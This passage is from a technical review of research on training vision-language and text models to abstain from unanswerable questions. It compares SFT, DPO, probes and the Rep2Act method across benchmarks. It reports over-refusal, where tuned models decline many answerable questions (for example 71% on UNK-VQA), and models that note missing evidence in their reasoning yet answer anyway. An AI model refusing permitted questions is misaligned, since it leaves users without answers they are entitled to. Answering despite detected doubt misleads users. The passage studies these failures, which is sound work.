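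The low scores also seem inconsistent with the paper's sample responses, in which the SFT model gives specific reasons. For example, when asked about pepperoni and mushrooms on some pizzas, it correctly lists the actual toppings instead. GPT-4o rated both InternVL models as more helpful after SFT, but not Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are bad.

The pizza response is more telling because it calls the question unanswerable "as per the query category definition of false premises", though no user has supplied such a definition. The phrase "query category definition" comes from the prompt used to generate the target refusals with GPT-4o and o1, and it evidently got into the targets. At least part of the explanation is imitation, although the model must also have used the image to name the toppings.

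The same prompt allowed GPT-4o and o1 to add background information after a refusal where necessary. Training on such responses could teach a model to continue after refusing, which may be one source of mixed responses.

### Preference training compared with SFT

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses. For an image $i$ and an unanswerable question $q$, let $o^{+}$ be the preferred response, a refusal, and $o^{-}$ the rejected one, a guess. The loss is

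$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(o^{+}\mid i,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^{+}\mid i,q)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(o^{-}\mid i,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^{-}\mid i,q)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference in brackets affects the loss. At the start of training the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and training multiplies the probability of the refusal by $e^{5}$ and divides that of the guess by $e^{15}$. The bracket is then 20 and the loss about 0.13.

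The loss would be just as low if the refusal had become no more likely and the guess had become $e^{20}$ times less likely. The model would then have learned only to avoid that guess, and might make another. The SFT loss, by contrast, falls only if the target refusal becomes more likely.

Suresh and colleagues also tested two variants, ORPO and SimPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so it still trains the refusal directly. SimPO uses no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses. The table gives the results without any added instruction.

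| Training | InternVL3-2B: refused | InternVL3-2B: mixed | InternVL3-8B: refused | InternVL3-8B: mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: refused | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 17.1% | 94.9% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 33.2% | 87.3% | 13.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
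| SimPO | 20.0% | 2.8% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 2.6% |

ORPO's results are close to SFT's, as expected, because ORPO includes the SFT loss. DPO's effect depends heavily on the model. It raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 54 points but that of InternVL3-8B by less than 5. Methods other than SFT also produce mixed responses. In every run with a refusal rate above 80%, including the DPO run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least 13% of the responses were mixed.

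These differences seem to depend on the training settings as well as on the method and model. In the original MoHoBench experiments, InternVL2.5-8B reached a refusal rate of 96.9% after DPO, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 99.6% after SimPO, compared with 38.9% for the same model and method in the table above. The two studies use different judges, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points, because their refusal rates for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B are fairly similar (28.9% and 34.7%). The table therefore doesn't show that SimPO can't teach refusal.

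### What an instruction achieves without training

Suresh and colleagues also instructed the untuned models to refuse and explain why if the image didn't contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. Placing this instruction before the question raised InternVL3-8B's refusal rate from 26.6% to 65.4%, an increase about 60% as large as the one from SFT. InternVL3-2B reached 40.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 65.0%. When the instruction came after the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 79.9% of the time, but the InternVL models refused less often than when it came first.

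The instruction produced far fewer mixed responses than SFT did, so counting only clean refusals narrows the gap. The ranges in this table are derived from the paper's counts as before.

| Clean refusals | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or instruction | 12–14% | 25–27% | 32–35% |
| Instruction before the question | 40–41% | 63–65% | 60–65% |
| Instruction after the question | 32–33% | 56–57% | 72–80% |
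| SFT | 60–72% | 73–83% | 77–82% |
| SFT, instruction before the question | 69% | 76–77% | 85% |
| DPO, instruction before the question | 69–75% | 68–70% | 79–86% |

SFT is clearly better than the instruction for InternVL3-2B and still ahead for InternVL3-8B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction after the question may do as well as SFT on 10,000 examples. With the instruction, InternVL3-2B refused 99.7% of questions after SFT and 75.1% after DPO, but according to the table, it gave at least about as many clean refusals after DPO. Mixed responses could account for the whole difference in the reported rates.

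Results with other instructions show that a model's decision to refuse depends on more than the evidence. InternVL3-2B refused more often (55.3%) when told simply to refuse requests that "should not be answered" than when told to check for evidence. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests doubled its refusal rate to 27.1%, even though the questions were harmless. Only 12 of those 244 refusals cited safety. For this model, any mention of refusing seems to make refusal more likely. The safety instruction had a smaller effect on InternVL3-8B and almost none on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

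Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or refused for 14% to 24% of questions, depending on the model and the instruction. The image and question stayed the same, so a model that based its decision on the evidence alone would have made the same decision both times.

### Whether the tuned models refuse answerable questions

Suresh and colleagues checked for over-abstention and found no clear evidence of it in the tuned models. They asked each model to "Explain what is in the image" for all 176 test images, and none of the tuned models refused. They also tested the models on 650 questions from MMMU. SFT changed accuracy by 0.0 points for InternVL3-2B, +0.9 for InternVL3-8B and −2.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and all three confidence intervals include zero. But the interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs from −4.8 to +0.5, so a moderate loss is possible.

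These results rule out a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses every question resembling those in MoHoBench. Image description requests and exam questions look nothing like a question about why the elephants have gathered. Since the training and test questions share a source and the same four categories, a model could score well by recognizing the style of question without checking the image. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions.

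The training mixture may encourage this shortcut. To prevent over-abstention, Zhu, Duan and colleagues combined 5,000 refusal examples with 5,000 examples from RLHF-V, a separate dataset of ordinary requests with corrected responses. Because the two halves come from different sources, any difference in style between them also predicts whether to refuse.

A better test would include near misses, which are answerable questions that closely resemble unanswerable ones. "Where is she going?" becomes answerable if the woman on the platform is holding a ticket marked "Edinburgh". "What is the purpose of the item on the table?" is clear enough if a phone is the only item there.

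Two models could each refuse 90% of the MoHoBench questions and describe every image correctly, but differ on the near misses, with one refusing 5% and the other 85%. The first is comparing the question with the image, while the second has mostly learned which kinds of question to refuse. Their MoHoBench refusal rates and description test results would not show this difference. VAD-R partly tests for it, since He and Chen report both a model's abstention recall and the share of answerable questions it answers.

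The KoNA experiments, which also used InternVL3-2B, show that this is a practical concern. SFT made the model worse at answerable queries built like the training queries but didn't change its TextVQA score, so an ordinary benchmark alone would not have revealed the loss. The tuned models in Suresh and colleagues' study could have a similar loss, but we can't infer its size from KoNA.

The original MoHoBench experiments don't measure over-abstention directly. MMMU accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points after SFT, which could reflect refusals, wrong answers or chance. In one DPO run, Zhu, Duan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions about images from the COCO photo collection. The model then refused 99.9% of unanswerable questions about images from another collection, but its MMMU accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 17.0%. That is worse than random guessing on four-option questions, so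 the model was probably refusing many of them or no longer choosing an option in the expected format. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Two InternVL models with the same training lost less than 2 points, so this may have been a single failed run.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) did find a modest rise in abstention on ordinary image questions. A model trained to decline abstained 3.9 points more often than the untuned one, and its accuracy fell by 3.6 points. A version given only the second stage of training abstained 1.3 points more often but lost 7.7 points of accuracy. Most of that loss must have come from worse answers, so counting refusals alone can also understate how much training to decline reduces accuracy.

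Filtering answers by uncertainty can involve the same trade-off as fine-tuning. Hasanov and colleagues found that it improved LLaVA-1.6's combined score mainly by making refusals more frequent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell.

### Over-abstention in text-only models

Text-only tests that include answerable questions have found much larger losses. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested language models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, including Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had fine-tuned to abstain. That model abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its baseline model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

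The refusals were also poorly targeted. Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions, of which its baseline model had answered about 170 (43.2%) correctly. It was right on 52.2% of the questions it did attempt, barely better than the baseline's 50.3%. If it had mainly declined questions it would have got wrong, this figure should have risen much more. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

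General instruction tuning can also raise abstention on answerable questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) calls this effect *abstention inflation*. The study tested three commercial language models on logic problems whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. They chose an arbitrary word such as "Triangular" almost as often when it replaced "Unknown". One model's response described another arbitrary word, "Cerulean", as a placeholder for uncertainty.

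When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had chosen it. The researchers take this as proof that the models could have answered, but guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 66% means it knows only about a third. Abstaining on the other two thirds may have been reasonable. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so they were not choosing it at random. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the option made little difference.

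Evidence for the link to training comes from comparing Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning. In the two smallest models, tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of unnecessary abstention. In the two largest, it still raised accuracy but changed abstention much less. Ling and colleagues suggest that the training examples don't distinguish abstaining because a problem has no answer from abstaining because it is hard, a form of the label conflict that CRaFT tries to reduce.

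Their experiments use no images and test general instruction tuning, not SFT on curated refusals. But Suresh and colleagues tuned VLMs with only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and if size affects abstention in VLMs as it does in Gemma, small models like these are the most likely to abstain unnecessarily.

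## Models that detect missing evidence but answer anyway

A VLM that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect that the evidence is missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Detection here means that the model's internal activations differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. Teaching a model to compare questions with images probably takes many varied curated examples, while teaching it to refuse when it already detects missing evidence might take only a few.

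### Asking whether a question can be answered

He and Chen asked eleven models the 300 test questions of VAD-R, their benchmark of unedited photographs, in two ways. Half of the questions are unanswerable. For direct answering, the prompt contained only the image and the question. For explicit judgment, it also asked "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and the model had to reply yes or no. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined or judged unanswerable, and the share of answerable questions that it answered or judged answerable.

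| Model | Direct: unanswerable | Direct: answerable | Judgment: unanswerable | Judgment: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source average (8) | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Closed-source average (3) | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7% | 100.0% | 49.7% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 100.0% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
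| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

The explicit question raises abstention recall by 67 points for the open-source models and by 79 points for the three closed-source models, which are all lightweight. But it also makes the models reject many answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged more than 60% of the answerable questions to be unanswerable, so its recall of 98.7% means little. GPT-5.4-mini is a better example of a model that detects missing evidence, because it classified about 90% of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions correctly.

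Extra caution can't fully explain the change. When asked whether questions were answerable, the open-source models judged 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and 22.8% of the answerable ones to be unanswerable. The difference is 55 points, compared with 11 points when the models answered directly.

VAD-R probably inflates the judgment scores because He and Chen kept only the unanswerable questions that another VLM had confirmed, which favours questions that a VLM can recognize as unanswerable when asked. This selection doesn't explain why models answer the same questions in direct mode. They might do so because the direct prompt doesn't rule out estimates, and someone who asks how many birds are sitting on a distant wire may be happy with one.

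The models declined unanswerable counting questions least often, and none of the eleven declined more than 13% of them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B declined none, although it declined two thirds of the unanswerable questions about where something is. When asked explicitly whether questions could be answered, it identified every unanswerable location question but only 43% of the unanswerable counting ones. This model therefore often fails to detect that a counting question is unanswerable, and it answers even those it can identify.

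### What a probe on hidden states can show

He and Chen also looked for the signal inside the models. At every layer, a VLM represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. They took the hidden state of the last prompt token, just before the response begins, and averaged it separately over the answerable and the unanswerable training questions. The line between the two averages gives a direction, and each new question $x$ gets a score for its position along it:

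$$z(x)=\frac{(h(x)-c)^{\top}\hat d}{\sigma}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state, $c$ is the midpoint between the unanswerable and answerable averages, $\hat d$ is the unit vector pointing from the first average to the second, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the scores in training. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

This score separated the two groups well on the 326 development questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen found the direction using the explicit judgment prompt, then applied it to hidden states from direct answering. The AUROC was 90.01%, compared with 91.95% for hidden states from the judgment prompt itself. For the 7B model, the figures were 93.98% and 94.51%. The hidden states therefore contain much the same signal whether or not the model is prompted for a judgment.

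A probe trained on labeled examples can extract information about answerability from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information when generating an answer. The probe may also be detecting a correlate of answerability. Over half of the unanswerable questions in VAD-R concern details that are too small or too low in resolution, so the probe's score might partly reflect the size of the queried object. The question-only and image-only probes can't rule this out, because detecting that size requires both the question and the image.

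A high AUROC also does not guarantee good decisions, because it measures only how well a classifier ranks the questions. He and Chen later trained a classifier on the 7B model's hidden states. It had an AUROC of 91.84% on the test questions, but only 63.33% of its decisions were correct at the standard threshold of 0.5, which was the wrong cutoff for its scores.

### Videos with labels from a physics simulator

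VAD-R's labels come from VLMs, whereas *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses videos generated by a physics simulator, which records how each scene ends. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable video. In another 500, the unanswerable video stops before a chaotic process, such as dice tumbling, has settled. The remaining 702 pairs keep the same video and change the question, for instance by asking about a ball of a colour that never appears.

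They score models with a measure that gives zero both for always answering and for always abstaining:

$$\text{PECS}=\text{accuracy}\times\max(0,\ \text{abstention recall}-\text{false abstention})$$

When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the best of sixteen VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised the best score to 0.568. The table shows the effect on four of the models. Accuracy and false abstention are measured on the answerable versions.

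| Model | Unanswerable declined: standard | Unanswerable declined: instructed | Answerable declined: standard | Answerable declined: instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

The instruction greatly improved abstention in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and made them decline very few answerable questions. The two smaller open models did worse. Qwen3-VL 8B gained only 11 points, and Gemma 4 E4B began to decline a quarter of the answerable questions. Most of the models still declined answerable questions less often than those in He and Chen's experiment, probably because the answerable videos show the outcome plainly, while many VAD-R questions concern small or partly hidden details. The tasks also differ, since these models could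 either answer or decline, while those in He and Chen's experiment had to say yes or no.

Models declined flawed questions about four times as often as questions whose evidence was missing from the video. GPT-5 Pro declined 23.8% of the flawed questions about chaotic scenes, but only 0.4% of the ordinary questions about videos that ended too soon. These ratios are rough because they come from an earlier evaluation in which some models abstained much less overall, but the gap is large enough that a good average on unanswerable questions could come mostly from noticing flawed questions rather than missing visual evidence.

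Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on one type of pair and tested them on another. This guards against the probes learning a surface feature such as the presence of a wall, since the chaotic videos contain no wall. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across twelve combinations and averaged 0.79. Only the highest figure appears in the abstract. Even the average is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best layer for each combination. The results hardly changed when they restricted the unanswerable examples to those the model had confidently answered, so the probes were not just detecting cases in which the model abstains anyway.

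Their next experiment tested whether the signal influences the response. They computed the average difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable examples of one type, and added it to the hidden states while Qwen3-VL-8B responded to examples of another type. With the "I don't know" instruction in the prompt, this raised abstention on answerable examples from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference from the hidden states for unanswerable examples lowered abstention from 67% to 32%. At equal strength, differences computed from the chaotic pairs had much less effect than those from the occlusion pairs, so the effect isn't simply the result of disturbing the model.

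Without the instruction, adding the difference raised abstention on answerable examples only from 0% to 1%. In this model, the signal seems to lead to a refusal only if the prompt makes refusing an option. This restriction was weaker in Gemma 4 E4B and absent in LLaVA-Video-7B, so it is not a general property of VLMs. Still, it suggests that refusal examples could teach some models that they may decline even when the prompt doesn't offer that option.

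### Doubt in the written reasoning

Models that reason in text before answering sometimes write that the evidence is missing and then answer anyway. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers per model and found doubt in 24% of the reasoning traces from the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL. That version abstained on 29% of all unanswerable examples, compared with 38% for the version without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with reasoning on (49%) than with it off (34%).

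Research on text-only models measures this gap more precisely. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models problems with missing premises. A language model judged whether each reasoning trace mentioned the missing information and whether the final response abstained. Their training method, Judge-Then-Solve, has the model state whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. The method uses SFT on 1,091 examples, then reinforcement learning.

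| Text-only model | Detected | Abstained | Abstained when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untuned | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untuned | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

Before training, both models noted the missing information on roughly half of the problems, but still answered about 60% of those. Training almost eliminated these answers. Nearly all of the Qwen3 model's remaining errors were on problems where it never mentioned anything missing, so making it abstain more reliably after detection would not fix them.

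The method also lowered accuracy on complete problems, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen3 model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), another text-only paper, also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not abstain accordingly.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning might use the signal poorly

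If a model already detects that evidence is missing, SFT on refusals should only need to teach it to begin its response accordingly. One reason SFT might do this badly is that the loss averages over every token of the target response, while very few of those tokens determine whether the model answers or abstains. This explanation comes from the loss formula, not from measurements.

In a target response of 60 tokens, a single token might determine whether the model answers or abstains. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.4 and each of the other 59 a probability of 0.8, the deciding token contributes −ln 0.4, or 0.92, to the total loss, and the others contribute 59 × 0.223, or about 13.2. The deciding token therefore accounts for only 6.5% of the loss. Raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.9 would turn a likely error into a fairly reliable choice, but it would lower the average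 loss per token by just 0.014. Raising the probability of each of the other tokens from 0.8 to 0.811 would lower the loss by the same amount, but it would only slightly improve the wording.

Later tokens don't help much with the decision, because during SFT the model predicts each of them with the correct opening already in place.

He and Chen found evidence against this explanation, at least as the main one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on target responses in four formats, either short or detailed, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. Short targets were brief answers or refusals such as "I cannot answer", while detailed ones gave full answers or named the missing evidence.

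| Target response | Action accuracy | Answerable: answered | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no reasoning | 63.00% | 98.00% | 28.00% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.33% | 81.33% | 73.33% |
| Detailed, no reasoning | 77.67% | 92.00% | 63.33% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 76.67% | 88.00% | 65.33% |

Short stock refusals were by far the worst targets for teaching models when to abstain, even though the decision makes up a large share of the loss in a refusal of a few tokens. Targets with reasons probably did better because naming the hidden or blurred object also trains the model to relate the question to the image, whereas "I cannot answer" is the same for every picture. The decision's smaller share of the loss may still limit what longer targets achieve, but the large gap between stock refusals and targets with reasons is more useful to anyone writing a curated dataset.

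### Training the decision separately

Rep2Act, He and Chen's own method, gives the decision its own token and its own losses. The model first outputs a token $b$, which is either A (answer) or U (unanswerable), followed by its reasoning $r$ and its final response $a$. The probability of the whole output given image $i$ and question $q$ is

$$\pi_\theta(b,r,a\mid i,q)=\pi_\theta(b\mid i,q)\;\pi_\theta(r\mid b,i,q)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid b,r,i,q).$$

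Training on this format with the ordinary SFT loss is a baseline that He and Chen call Route-SFT. Rep2Act adds three further losses.

The *routing loss* trains a small linear classifier to predict answerability from the hidden states. It reads an average over the later layers (25 to 35 in the 3B model), where the probes found the clearest separation. If $P^H(y\mid i,q)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$, the loss is

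$$L_{\text{route}}=-\ln P^H(y\mid i,q).$$

The *margin loss* acts on the decision token itself. Let $v_A$ and $v_U$ be the model's raw scores for the two tokens, before their conversion into probabilities, and let $s$ be +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. Then

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma-s\,(v_A-v_U)\bigr).$$

He and Chen set $\gamma$ to 1. If an unanswerable question has $v_A=2.0$ and $v_U=1.5$, the loss is 1.5. The loss reaches zero when $v_U$ exceeds $v_A$ by at least 1, which gives U a probability of at least about 73% if only the two tokens are considered.

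The margin loss is not divided by the length of the response. In the 60-token example, the SFT loss raises the raw score of the correct decision token with a gradient of 0.6/60, or 0.01. The margin loss, with the weight of 0.2 that He and Chen used, adds a gradient of 0.2, which is twenty times as large.

A correct token is of little use if the text after it ignores the decision, so the *route-contrastive loss* ties the two together. The method feeds the same target text to the model twice, once after the correct token $y$ and once after the opposite token $\bar y$. Let $N_r$ and $N_a$ be the average negative log-likelihoods of the reasoning and the final response. The loss is

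$$g=\tfrac12\bigl[N_r(\bar y)-N_r(y)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[N_a(\bar y)-N_a(y)\bigr],\qquad L_{\text{RC}}=\max(0,\ \delta-g),$$

with $\delta$ set to 0.1. If the text is equally likely after either token, $g$ is zero and the loss is 0.1. It disappears once the correct token makes the text sufficiently more likely than the wrong one does.

The full objective combines these with the SFT loss $L_{\text{LM}}$:

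$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+L_{\text{route}}+0.2\,L_{\text{margin}}+L_{\text{RC}}$$

Rep2Act first trains the classifier alone, keeping the VLM's weights fixed, and then trains the classifier and a set of LoRA weights together. At test time, it averages the classifier's probability with the probability from the token scores, weighting them equally in the 3B model. It inserts A or U based on this average, and the model writes the rest.

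### How much the extra losses add

The table shows action accuracy on VAD-R for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. "Consistent" is the share of responses that follow their own decision token.

| Training | Action accuracy | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | – |
| Route-SFT | 76.67% | – |
| Rep2Act without margin or contrastive loss | 73.00% | 95.67% |
| Rep2Act without contrastive loss | 78.33% | 89.00% |
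| Rep2Act without margin loss | 78.00% | 99.67% |
| Rep2Act | 86.33% | 99.33% |

Plain SFT accounts for 20 of the 30 points that Rep2Act gains over the untuned model. The decision token doesn't help by itself, since detailed targets without one reached 76.67% to 77.67%. Adding only the classifier didn't help either.

The margin and contrastive losses each add about 5 points, and together they add 13. They may work better together because the margin loss does more to improve the decision, while the contrastive loss makes the response match it. With only the margin loss, 11% of the responses contradicted their own token, so some improved decisions never reached the user. However, in runs with a weaker contrastive loss, raising the weight of the margin loss from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered action accuracy from 82.33% to 75.67%.

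The 10-point advantage over Route-SFT amounts to 29 of the 300 test questions, which is more than chance would easily produce. It may be slightly inflated, because the final weights are the best of those He and Chen tried on the same questions.

The untuned 3B model already made the right judgment on 74.7% of the questions when asked explicitly, so Route-SFT mainly made it do unprompted what it could already do on request. Rep2Act scored 12 points higher, so it seems to use the hidden states better than the model does when it answers yes or no.

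For the 7B model, training improved recognition even less. LVLM-LP, the baseline that leaves the VLM unchanged, classified 87.33% of the questions correctly using only the scores the model assigns to possible first tokens. Rep2Act classified 88.33% correctly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) similarly estimates a VLM's confidence from its hidden states and attention patterns, but does so to withhold mistakes in reading text.

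He and Chen's failed first attempt also suggests that the main problem is expression. They added a loss to Route-SFT that pulled the score $z$ in direct answering towards its value under the judgment prompt, but this raised action accuracy by only two questions, from 76.67% to 77.33%. They argue that changing an internal score affects the decision token only indirectly. A simpler explanation is that the loss had little to improve, because the hidden states in direct answering already separated the two groups almost as well as those under the judgment prompt.

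Better abstention again came with more refusals of questions the model should have answered. The untuned 3B model answered every answerable question, but after Rep2Act it declined 13% of them. If every wrong decision counts equally, Rep2Act makes more correct decisions than the untuned model only when at least 16% of questions are unanswerable. The threshold is about 19% against plain SFT on detailed targets without reasoning, which declined fewer answerable questions than Rep2Act.

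### Correct decisions with wrong reasons

Action accuracy doesn't depend on the reason for a refusal, so LVLM-LP scored high with the 3B model despite many bad responses. On 166 of the 300 test questions, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining but gave a wrong answer or failed to identify what was missing.

One VAD-R question asks for the number on a distant blue billboard that is too blurred to read. The untuned model gave a number. LVLM-LP declined, but its stated reason was that the image contained no blue billboard. He and Chen's model, Rep2Act, also declined, and its response described the billboard as too far away and out of focus. Both refusals count as correct actions, but a user would learn only from Rep2Act's response that a closer photograph might help.

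Even a correct explanation doesn't show how the model reached its decision. In Rep2Act, the decision token comes before the reasoning, so the written reasons can't have influenced the decision. The contrastive loss also trains the model to write text that matches the token. When the model wrongly outputs U for an answerable question, it will probably give a plausible but false account of what is missing from the picture.

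## Whether trained abstention carries over to new questions and survives further training

He and Chen made VAD-R's test questions the same way as its training questions, so Rep2Act's gains on them are weak evidence that it would improve on other kinds of unanswerable question. Users don't follow any dataset's rules when they write questions. Developers also often keep training a model after teaching it to abstain, and the later training may undo what it learned.

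### Rep2Act on two unfamiliar benchmarks

He and Chen tested their 3-billion-parameter Rep2Act model, without further training, on TUBench's questions about code, geometry, tables and general images, and on 9,832 questions from UNK-VQA. Rep2Act adds three losses to SFT. The transfer results don't include a model trained with plain SFT, which might do better or worse.

Every row uses the same training data, which combines VAD-R's 1,226 training questions with the 3,406 examples from ScienceQA and VizWiz. For TUBench and UNK-VQA, the last four columns are derived from the paper's accuracies, class-averaged recalls and question counts.

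| Test set | Action accuracy: before | Action accuracy: after | Unanswerable declined: before | Unanswerable declined: after | Answerable answered: before | Answerable answered: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 56.67% | 86.33% | 13% | 86% | 100% | 87% |
| TUBench | 53.27% | 56.84% | 9% | 22% | 96% | 90% |
| UNK-VQA | 50.64% | 55.38% | 19% | 78% | 87% | 29% |

Training produces a gain of 30 points on familiar questions, but only 3.6 points on TUBench and 4.7 on UNK-VQA. The UNK-VQA result is worse despite the slightly larger gain. Before training, the model answered most of the answerable and unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA. Afterwards, it declined most of both, including 71% of the answerable ones. A model that declined every question would have an action accuracy of 53.8%, only 1.5 points below Rep2Act's.

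On TUBench, the model became somewhat more selective, declining 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and 6 points more of the answerable ones. If all errors count equally, this is a net improvement when more than about 30% of questions are unanswerable. That threshold is 16% on VAD-R and about 50% on UNK-VQA.

On TUBench and UNK-VQA, Rep2Act largely loses the ability to rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones. Its AUROC falls from 92.98% on VAD-R to 57.19% on TUBench and 57.71% on UNK-VQA, where 50% is chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the drop. Changing the VLM's weights doesn't seem to be the cause either, because LVLM-LP leaves them unchanged and its AUROC still falls from 90.71% to 57.07% on TUBench and 55.55% on UNK-VQA. LVLM-LP declined about 95% of all questions on UNK-VQA.

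Part of the drop probably comes from the tests. Semantic entropy, a method that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, isn't trained on unanswerable examples, yet its AUROC also falls, from 69.44% on VAD-R to 53.54% and 51.34%. UNK-VQA's labels may also be inconsistent, since Kim, Song and Lim could barely predict them even from the question and image together. Rep2Act may therefore have been right to decline some of the questions labeled answerable. It's hard to say how far short Rep2Act falls without results from a model trained on UNK-VQA itself, which would show how much of the benchmark is learnable.

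Visual contrastive decoding, which involves no abstention training, is a useful comparison. It compares the model's token scores for the original image with those for a noisy copy, and favours tokens that depend on the picture. It raised action accuracy on TUBench to 55.65%, a gain two thirds as large as Rep2Act's, but reached only 52.43% on UNK-VQA.

The usual check for side effects does not reveal the problem on UNK-VQA. On the ordinary visual-question benchmarks POPE, GQA and TextVQA, Rep2Act scored within 0.4 points of the untuned 3B model, and He and Chen conclude that the method doesn't cause excessive refusal. But they ran those tests with a different decision rule, which used only the decision-token scores and left out the hidden-state classifier. The questions also don't resemble UNK-VQA's edited ones. As with KoNA, a model can keep its scores on ordinary benchmarks and still decline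 many answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones.

### Results with the benchmarks' own prompts

He and Chen base their claim that Rep2Act generalizes effectively partly on another set of TUBench results. These use the benchmark's official scoring and its official prompts, which explicitly ask a model to identify unanswerable questions. F1 treats "unanswerable" as the positive class, and content accuracy also requires the right answer to each answerable question.

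| TUBench questions | F1: untuned | F1: Rep2Act | Accuracy: untuned | Accuracy: Rep2Act | Content accuracy: untuned | Content accuracy: Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.0% | 42.1% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 27.9% | 34.4% |
| General images | 69.1% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 68.2% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| Geometry | 23.2% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 37.8% |
| Tables | 19.0% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
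| Average | 29.6% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 64.9% | 42.4% | 48.9% |

This is better evidence of transfer than the direct-answering results. Content accuracy rises by 6.5 points on average, and a model can't achieve that just by declining more questions, because it would lose correct answers. The much larger gain in F1 is weaker evidence, because F1 rewards indiscriminate refusal. A model that declined everything would average an F1 of about 65% here, higher than any model in the paper.

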